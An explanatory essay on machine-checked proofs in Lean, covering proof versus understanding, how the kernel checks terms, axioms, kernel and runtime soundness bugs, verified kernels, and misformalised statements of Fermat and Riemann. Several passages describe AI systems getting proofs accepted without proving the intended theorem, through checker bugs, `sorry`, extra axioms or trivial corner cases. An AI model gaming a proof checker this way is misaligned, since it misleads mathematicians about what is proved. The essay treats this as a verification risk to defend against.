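# Verification without understanding in mathematics: machine-checked proofs, justified belief and theory building

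## What is the difference between checking a proof and understanding it?

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads, step by step, from statements mathematicians already accept to a new one, the theorem. People want to be sure that the theorem is true and to see why. Checking a proof means confirming that each step follows from what came before. Understanding is harder to define, but it includes seeing what makes the theorem hold and being able to use the idea elsewhere. Computers can now check proofs without any person following the argument. AI systems write proofs for them to check, including the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. This has made an old question in the philosophy of mathematics practical: what does someone have if they know that a theorem passed the check but cannot say why it is true?

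### One theorem, two proofs

Add up the odd numbers from 1 and the totals come out as squares: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The theorem, which appears in an online collection of proofs as ProofWiki's *Odd Number Theorem*, is that the pattern never stops. For every whole number n from 1 upwards,

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

Checking individual cases, however many, does not prove a statement about every whole number. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41.

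Mathematical induction covers all the cases in two steps. For n = 1, the formula is 1 = 1², which is true. Suppose it holds for some number k, so that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1. Adding it gives k² + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)², so the formula also holds for k + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every n.

The other proof is a picture. Start with a single cell and keep enlarging it to the next square. Here the cells of each new layer carry the same digit:

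```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Enlarging a square of side k takes k cells along one edge, k along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2k + 1, the next odd number. Each odd number counts the cells in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

Both proofs establish the theorem, but many readers feel that only the second shows them why it holds. One reason is that the induction cannot start until somebody has guessed n². The induction confirms the guess without showing where it came from, whereas the square is in the picture from the beginning. The picture can also help readers find other results. A reader who has grasped it can ask what shell of blocks turns a cube of side k into the next cube, work out that the shell has 3k² + 3k + 1 blocks, and conclude that 1, 7, 19 and 37 must add up to a cube, which is 64,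 or 4³.

The contrast between the two proofs is not sharp, though. The equation k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² describes adding the L-shaped border to a square. A drawing of a four-by-four square proves something about all squares only if the reader sees that the border fits at every size, which is the induction step. Some philosophers find the induction more explanatory than the picture. In *Developing new picture proofs*, Sangwin and Tanswell use the same theorem to ask what makes people judge two proofs to be the same or different.

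Nor does the difference come down to pictures against symbols. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example with no picture in it. Take two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, 4² + 7². School algebra proves that this always happens, because multiplying out confirms that

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

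Anyone can check that line, but it doesn't explain why the result is true. The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, they are the norms of two Gaussian integers. Their product is then the norm of the product of those integers, so it is also a sum of two squares. The second proof takes more preparation, but number theorists still use its ideas.

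Avigad quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré on what readers miss if they only check each line of a proof. Poincaré thought most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

### Informal and formal proof

All four arguments above are informal proofs, which are written for human readers, as in a journal, and leave out routine steps. For example, none of them includes a justification for the claim that (k + 1)² equals k² + 2k + 1. A sceptic could ask for a reason, and then a reason for that reason, until they reached the axioms, the statements that mathematicians accept as starting points without proof.

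A formal proof spells out every step in an exact language, and each step follows a stated rule. To formalise the induction above, someone has to expand (k + 1) × (k + 1) by the distributive law, which is itself a theorem that has to be derived from the axioms. The picture can't be used directly, so someone has to replace the grid with a set of pairs of numbers, define each border as a set of such pairs, and prove how many pairs it contains.

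On what Avigad calls the standard view, an informal proof is correct only if it could be turned into a formal one. Mathematicians rarely did this because the formal versions are enormous. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give figures for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. A few hundred printed pages became about half a million lines of code, and then hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At a thousand steps an hour, a pace that Yu and Jia call generous, a full-time reader would need about fifty years to read the first hundred million.

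A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write formal proofs that it checks mechanically. A small program inside it, the kernel, ultimately accepts or rejects each proof. A checked theorem is a formal statement whose formal proof a kernel has accepted. Even obvious facts need a proof. Science News, in *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, repeats a story from Kevin Hartnett's history of the proof assistant Lean about a user who could not go on until he had proved that 2 is not equal to 1.

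Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura wrote it as a debugging program and released it as open-source code in 2013. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check his complicated new proof, and they confirmed it. Lean itself contains little mathematics. Its users write and review the definitions and theorems in a shared library called Mathlib, so that the next person can cite the distributive law without proving it again.

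### Belief, knowledge and understanding

Philosophers were asking what a good reason adds to a true belief long before there were computers. In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), Socrates says that a man who has never travelled to the town of Larisa, but has the right opinion about which road leads there, would guide others as well as a man who knew the way. He explains why knowledge is still prized more by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless their owner tied them down. True opinions are good to have while they stay, he says, but they wander off until one "makes them fast with causal reasoning" and they become knowledge.

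The modern version of the idea in this passage is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief: a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the third condition with a man who is sure, for no particular reason, that a coin will land tails. If it does, he was right, but he did not know. A person can have good reason in this sense even if nobody has argued for the belief. For example, most people know that five plus five is ten but would not know how to justify it.

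According to the encyclopedia, philosophers usually call this the traditional analysis, although mostly its twentieth-century critics spelled it out. The encyclopedia also notes that almost all epistemologists now accept that there are counterexamples, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described one in which thirsty travellers take a mirage for water, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock. The analysis is still useful as a list of requirements for knowledge, even if the list is incomplete.

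In Plato's *Meno*, a person ties down an opinion by working out why it is true. The modern condition for knowledge is weaker, since it requires only a good reason to believe something. A reliable timetable gives a traveller good reason to believe that the train leaves at nine, but doesn't explain why it leaves then. Whitney Schwab argues in *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* that Plato's word *epistēmē*, usually translated as "knowledge", is better read as "understanding", and that justification is the wrong notion to bring to the dialogue. If that is right, a computer's check might meet the modern condition for knowledge but not Plato's.

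We can ask whether a theorem is true, whether we have good reason to believe it, whether we know it, and whether we understand why it holds. These questions can have different answers, as the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² shows. It was true before anybody thought about it. A child who has tried six cases has some reason to expect the seventh to work, but not a reason that mathematicians accept as settling the theorem. An adult who looks the theorem up in a trustworthy book has a much better reason and, in the ordinary sense, knows it, without having any idea why it is true. Someone who has followed the proof by induction no longer depends on the book, but may still find the result strange until they see each odd number as an L-shaped border that extends one square to the next.

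### Why one reading used to settle everything

Working mathematicians seldom had to separate these questions, because an expert who read a proof and was convinced by it had settled them all. To check the argument, the expert had to follow it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a valid derivation that a mechanical procedure can check, while a proof in the intelligible sense gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and build on. De Toffoli and Duede argue that the two used to go together because nobody could produce an enormously complicated valid proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

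Checking a proof and understanding it have never gone together perfectly. Avigad observes that mathematicians quite often verify a proof line by line and feel that they have not fully understood it. Mathematicians can also have an important insight without a complete proof. De Toffoli and Duede give the example of William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces, a major insight whose proofs were so incomplete that two critics thought it could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others.

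Computers weakened the connection between checking a proof and understanding it by taking over part of the checking. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. By Yu and Jia's count, their argument left 1,936 configurations for a computer to check. In a passage that Avigad quotes, Thurston said the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the result and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Still, Appel and Haken had designed the argument and could explain what the computer was checking and why.

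Once AI also writes the formal proof, there may be nobody who can say that much. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it within a day and looked forward to the work that would explain its ideas. A year earlier, Yu and Jia had written that the old idea of mathematical truth as an argument people can fully comprehend "is rapidly losing force". This is an odd claim about truth, since mathematical facts don't depend on anyone understanding them, but it has held up well as a description of what mathematicians will accept as proved.

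Two claims are now in dispute: that a checked theorem can be valuable without a theory that explains it, and that something of mathematical importance is still missing without that theory. The claims are compatible, and De Toffoli and Duede hold both. Discussing OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, they call the Lean proof a genuine contribution that secures certainty, but say that OpenAI has supplied an answer where mathematicians wanted a solution.

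Others argue for the second thesis much more strongly. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected to a "new value system" that ranks technical validity above clarity and understanding. It added that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate resolved the complaint about certainty almost immediately, but it did not address the objection to the value system.

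The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is not sure what formalisation adds "besides certainty". In *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) he asks readers to imagine a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and whether they would find it satisfying if they could not understand it. Most mathematicians would probably say no, but their dissatisfaction is weak support for the second thesis. If only a pleasant feeling is missing, mathematics itself has lost nothing. To support the thesis, we need to identify something that people can do with an explained theorem but not with an unexplained one, such as going on from the L-shaped borders to cubes.

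The first thesis has its own difficulty. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a view now common among mathematicians, that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and lose value as a proxy once machines can generate them without it. Anyone defending an unexplained theorem therefore cannot appeal to the prestige that proofs earned when understanding came with them. They have to defend the theorem as a statement that people can rely on and use.

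## What does a proof assistant check, and how can the check fail?

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text, so that a computer can catch a program that tries to multiply a name by a date. Lean checks proofs the same way. Every statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term, or expression, of that type. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

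### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In Lean, "3 : Nat" means that 3 is a term of the type Nat, the natural numbers. Likewise, "p : A" means that p is a proof of the statement A. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains logical connectives in programming terms. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

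A proof of a "for every" statement, like a proof of an "implies" statement, is a function. A proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², for every n, takes any number n and returns a proof for that n. Induction builds this function from a proof for 0, where Lean's natural numbers start, and a second function that turns a proof for any k into a proof for k + 1.

The underlying language is small. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives a minimal version with six kinds of expression: variables, named constants, functions, applications of a function to an argument, "for all" types (which include implications), and universes, which are the types of types. Prop, the type of all statements, is a universe.

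Here is a complete proof that "A and B" implies "B and A", where ∧ means "and":

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The statement stands before the sign `:=` and the proof after it. The proof is a function that takes a proof h of A ∧ B, extracts its right half and its left half, and pairs them in the opposite order. Before this reaches the kernel, Lean fills in the details that the author left out, such as which two statements `And.intro` is joining. The kernel then works from the inside outwards:

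| Part of the term | Its type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | A ∧ B | The function takes a proof of A ∧ B |
| `And.right A B h` | B | `And.right A B` turns proofs of A ∧ B into proofs of B |
| `And.left A B h` | A | `And.left A B` turns proofs of A ∧ B into proofs of A |
| `And.intro B A` | B → A → B ∧ A | It needs a proof of B, then a proof of A |
| `And.intro B A (And.right A B h) (And.left A B h)` | B ∧ A | Both arguments have the types it needs |
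| `fun h => …` | A ∧ B → B ∧ A | It turns a proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B ∧ A |

The last type is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, `And.intro B A` would have received a proof of A where it needs a proof of B, and the kernel would have rejected the term.

Sometimes the kernel also has to calculate. For example, it checks 2 + 2 = 4 by using the definition of addition to turn 2 + 2 into 4, so that the two sides match. Under Carneiro's rules, two expressions count as equal when steps like this turn one into the other. Another such step is substituting an argument into the body of a function.

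### Why the kernel can ignore who wrote the proof

Few people write long proofs as terms. They use tactics, which are small programs that build the term for them:

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

`intro h` begins the function, `constructor` splits the goal into two halves, and each `exact` line supplies a proof of one half. More powerful tactics search for a whole proof. An AI system can write either the tactics or the term.

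The kernel checks a proof term in the same way regardless of who produced it, how confident they were, how many attempts failed or whether anyone had an idea. A faulty tactic can waste its user's time, but the kernel will reject any faulty term it produces. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the software that prepares terms for the kernel is "untrusted by design", because the system should not rely on that software to refuse to build a bad term. People therefore have to trust one small program instead of every program and person that helped to find the proof. In *Lecture 14*, notes for a course on cryptography and machine learning, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proof terms makes Lean a natural fit for AI.

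The division works because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Similarly, at each point in a formal proof the kernel is given a term and a rule for finding its type, whereas the author had to choose that term from unlimited possibilities. People spent years writing Mathlib, which now has 2.5 million lines. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one recent kernel checks all of it in about 100 seconds.

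Checking can be slow, because a short term can require a very long calculation. Even then, the kernel can work without an overview of the argument. It would check a proof of a famous conjecture with the same kinds of step as in the table above, only many more of them, and it would not produce a summary of why the theorem is true.

### What acceptance establishes

When a correctly working kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's rules together with any axioms that the proof uses. The command `#print axioms` lists those axioms. For `and_swap` the list is empty. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, allows three:

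- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different things as the same. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour, and this axiom makes them equal in a new type of clock hours.
- `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and supplies a member, without saying which.

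Together these imply the law of excluded middle, the principle that for any statement, either it or its negation holds. Most mathematicians use this law without thinking about it whenever they prove a statement by showing that its negation leads to a contradiction.

The printed list of axioms leaves out the strong assumptions built into the rules of Lean's type theory. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, removed all three axioms, assumed only excluded middle, and still proved in that type theory that ZF is consistent. ZF is the usual set theory without the axiom of choice, and a system is consistent if it doesn't lead to a contradiction. A short list of axioms therefore doesn't show that a proof assumes very little.

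Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro compared Lean's assumptions with ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually take as their foundation. Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the ordinary operations of set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match. Lean proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if the extended set theory proves it. Such statements cover a great deal of mathematics because a set of whole numbers can encode a real number. Anyone who trusts the extended set theory on these statements therefore has as much reason to trust Lean's theory on them.

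Their result matters because consistency alone doesn't make theorems true. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, then by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". The new system then has a false theorem. For some statements, however, consistency is enough. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number above 2 would not be the sum of two primes, and Lean could prove that by checking every possible pair. A Lean proof of the conjecture would contradict that proof, so if Lean is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. The same argument works for the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to an inequality that a computer could test for one whole number after another. The argument fails for the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of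 primes that differ by 2, because no finite calculation could refute that claim.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The theorem applies to any system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Confidence in Lean therefore has to come from outside it. Carneiro constructed a model of Lean's types inside set theory, but relying on that model means relying on set theory. Mathematicians trust set theory partly because they have a picture of the sets it describes, and partly because they have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. The model also requires inaccessible cardinals, a further assumption that most ordinary mathematics doesn't need.

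### Proofs that do not compile and proofs with gaps

All of this assumes that a kernel has accepted the proof, but "checked in Lean" is often a claim about code that the reader has not run. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, explained how to judge such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. He expected the OpenAI proofs to pass, but for many of them nobody had yet done all four tests. Whether the two statements match is a separate problem, because a kernel cannot check what the author meant.

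To compile the code, Lean reads the files, runs the tactics, builds the terms and sends them to the kernel. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's discussion forum, observed that proofs by cranks and AI systems often don't compile. The community's checklist includes less obvious problems. A project can compile without errors because the file with the main theorem was never part of the build. Lean also changes every month, so a file without a record of the version it needs may compile only on its author's computer.

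Very large proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. It lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. In principle anyone can check a formal proof, but few people own a computer like that. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean project runs its author's programs, which could in theory delete files.

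Code that compiles may still have gaps. Lean users write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof so that they can work on the rest first. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces `sorry` by using it as the whole proof that 2 equals 2. Lean would also accept it, with a warning, as a proof that 2 equals 3. The gap appears in the theorem's list of axioms as `sorryAx`, which the Lean documentation says "can be used to prove anything".

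Authors can also add axioms of their own, including false ones. Adding an axiom can be legitimate, though. Number theorists have published many results that assume an unproved conjecture, and someone could formalise such a result by adding the conjecture as an axiom. The kernel's acceptance then establishes that the result follows if the conjecture is true, and `#print axioms` lists the conjecture. For this reason Rute would not rule out extra axioms altogether. Other entries in the output of `#print axioms` show that a proof depends on Lean's compiler, the much larger program that turns Lean code into instructions for the computer. These entries add nothing to the mathematics, but a reader who accepts the proof has to trust far more software than the kernel.

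How thoroughly to check a proof depends on its source. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. For an honest proof, the check marks that Lean displays beside the theorem are enough. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends running them through a separate tool, the comparator. The comparator starts from a statement that the reader trusts and tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms. This is sensible even if AI systems have no wish to deceive anyone, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might find a way to do so without proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug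 in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. A soundness bug lets it accept a proof of something that doesn't follow. One such bug can make every statement provable, because if the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, anything follows from it.

Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its whole release history. The Lean 4 kernel added features, mainly to make it faster, and these introduced some bugs. Carneiro writes that "We are all human" and concludes that good intentions are not enough.

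In the summer of 2026 people began to find kernel bugs with AI. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July describe the fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour later, and he emphasised that the fault was in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory.

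The disproof had also passed a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language. According to de Moura, it passed because of an unrelated bug in a version of nanoda that was a week out of date. Its developers had already fixed the bug, and the current version would have rejected the disproof. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used an AI specialised in security to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

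The logician Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that these bugs point to a fault in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. Mathematicians often define things step by step, such as a sequence given by its first term and a rule for the next. Lean's kernel includes general rules for such definitions. In HOL Light, an older proof assistant, the kernel has only a few basic principles, and the developers derived the rest from them outside the kernel. A mistake in that derivation might stop a definition from working, but it couldn't produce a contradiction. Paulson prefers deriving the rules to building them into the kernel, though he admits that the work is like "breaking rocks".

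Paulson also doubts the value of second checkers. Lean stores each proof as a term so that other programs can recheck it. In the older design, which Robin Milner introduced about fifty years ago, a program can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's rules, so it doesn't need to store the proof. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find it won't start when the first car breaks down. He said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

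Selsam's results, which de Moura reported two days later, weaken the second objection, since nanoda would have rejected any false proof that relied on those bugs. They don't address the first objection. Lean's developers seem to accept part of it, because they are now simplifying the kernel's rules. Agreement between kernels should also give us less confidence if one was partly copied from another. Carneiro's own checker, Lean4Lean, had the same mistake as the official kernel because he had based that part on the official code.

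### Kernels with proofs of their own

Carneiro lists three ways to make a kernel more reliable: test it, rewrite it independently, or prove it correct. He thinks testing is weakest against soundness bugs, which tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. Developers have written many kernels independently. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, but he thought the real solution was a checker proved never to accept a false theorem.

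Breitner's first attempt was less ambitious. On 30 July 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, to build a checker that would justify each of its steps inside a simple version of set theory. Every proof it accepted would then have a second proof in set theory, though this would not show that the checker was right in general. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, so Breitner set out instead to prove once and for all that a checker was right.

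The result was con-leche, which de Moura announced in October. Claude wrote both the kernel and its correctness proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche's model is based on Carneiro's, in which each type stands for a set and each term for a member of that set. A true statement stands for a set with one member, and a false statement for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would have to stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members.

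This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking, the kind of mistake behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The proof still assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, so it doesn't get around Gödel's theorem. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have made it accept a faulty one. That would take an unlucky coincidence, though, and other kernels can check the same proof.

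A correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer if the software that runs it is faulty. Con-leche relies on Lean's compiler and its runtime, the supporting code that handles tasks like managing memory and working with very large numbers. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Marc Ilunga describes how his team, using GPT-5.6, found a runtime bug that made Lean display its check marks beside an absurdly short "proof" of the theorem. The kernel's logic was not at fault, and Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

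To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler or runtime would have the same bug as Lean's, so a false proof would be unlikely to pass both kernels. Lean now includes both, along with nanoda and Lean4Lean, and a single command runs them all. But de Moura says the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to projects of tens of millions of lines.

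Faulty hardware can also make the check fail. A memory chip can flip a bit, and no proof about a program guarantees that a particular computer ran it correctly. Repeating the check on a different machine makes it less likely that a hardware fault, a damaged file or a faulty operating system affected the result.

In everyday use, the other problems on Buzzard's list may be much more common than kernel bugs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how the maintainers of a small website checked its 26 Lean files against his four questions. Six kernels accepted all 26. But two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others now depended on `Classical.choice`, which the site's own lists of axioms left out. For example, a theorem about even numbers came to depend on the axiom when Lean was updated, although nobody had changed the file. Thirteen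 of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved, which was the most frequent fault and one that no kernel could have detected.

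## How do we know that the checked statement is the intended one?

Even a bug-free kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. Before anyone relies on a checked theorem, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the mathematics it is supposed to express.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. On Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. With a shorter name and the variables in a different order, it reads:

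```
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts the statement. There are many other counterexamples, such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³. To repair the statement, the author has to add that a, b and c are greater than 0.

Readers of Fermat's Last Theorem assume by convention that the numbers start at 1. If a Lean definition of the theorem allows zeros, the statement is false, but Lean still compiles it without an error. No proof of the false statement would compile, but *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) points out that a proof of its negation would. An AI system that took zeros to be allowed could therefore produce a formally certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

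Mathematicians would spot that mistake at once because they know the theorem is true. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to notice. Suppose the author remembers to exclude 0 but accidentally adds the condition a ≥ c. Then aⁿ is at least as large as cⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ must be larger than cⁿ. The resulting statement is true and can be proved in a few lines, and Lean accepts the proof of `FLT`.

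### Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

The Riemann hypothesis is about a function called ζ (zeta), whose input s is a complex number. Such a number has the form x + yi, like a Gaussian integer, but x and y can be any real numbers. Its real part is x. When the real part of s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For example, ζ(2) = π²/6. For other values of s the sum does not converge, but ζ has exactly one differentiable extension to all complex numbers except 1. The zeros of the extended function, the points where it equals 0, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros have real part ½, apart from some whose positions were already known.

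Mathlib's statement of this fits on one line. Here are its clauses, with what would happen if each were missing or slightly different:

| Clause | Meaning | With a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, | With real numbers (ℝ) instead, the statement is true and fairly easy, because every real zero is a negative even number |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0 | Without it, the statement is false: s = 2 is a counterexample |
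| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on | Without it, the statement is false: s = −2 is a counterexample |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, | Without it, the statement is equivalent, but only because of the value that Mathlib happens to give ζ(1) |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. | With ≤ instead of =, the statement is equivalent, because the remaining zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, whose real parts add up to 1 |

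Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the third and fourth clauses in turn and uses Lean to prove the consequence of each removal. The third clause excludes the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. These are zeros of ζ, so without the clause ζ(−2) = 0 alone refutes the statement. Because n starts at 0, the clause has to use n + 1 to begin the list at −2. Writing `-2 * n` instead would also exclude s = 0, which would be harmless because ζ(0) = −½, not 0.

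The clause about s = 1 concerns a point where ζ has no value, because the sum there becomes 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. But a Lean function must have a value for every input of its type, so developers usually assign a meaningless "junk value" where the mathematical function is undefined. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

Nobody chose the junk value of ζ(1). It results from choices made earlier in the construction, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain. At s = 1 their definition of ζ reduces to

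ζ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1 − 1/(1 − 1),

where Λ₀ is an auxiliary function with a proper value everywhere. Λ₀(1) is about 0.023 and Lean takes the last term to be 0, so ζ(1) comes out at about −0.977.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Loeffler first announced did not exclude s = 1, a problem that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. If the junk value at 1 had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Loeffler and Stoll needed a "lengthy and quite delicate computation" to find the value and show that it was not 0. The original statement was therefore equivalent to the right one, but only by luck. The statement now excludes s = 1, so readers don't need to know the junk value to check it.

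The obvious Lean translation of the extended Riemann hypothesis is provably false. The hypothesis applies the Riemann hypothesis to Dedekind zeta functions, each of which belongs to a number system such as the one built from the Gaussian integers. Mathlib defines these functions only by their infinite sums, and Lean gives any sum that does not converge the value 0. Mathlib's version of every Dedekind zeta function is therefore 0 at s = ¾, for instance, which contradicts the hypothesis. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of conjectures in Lean, deliberately leaves the extended hypothesis out for this reason.

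The November 2026 release also proves similar theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that help to count the primes in sequences like 1, 5, 9, 13. Artificial Wasteland looked closely at these statements because they are the release's own, not Mathlib's. One of them covers every s whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the word "strictly" is essential. To see why, remove the even terms from the sum for ζ:

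1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s)

This is one of the simplest Dirichlet L-functions. Its first factor is 0 whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. If the author had typed ≤ instead of the first <, those points would have made the statement false.

Loeffler and Stoll warned in 2025 that such oversights could mislead people once AI systems were searching for proofs. A system might settle a much easier statement by exploiting a corner case of no mathematical interest, while mathematicians believed it had settled the conjecture.

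### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

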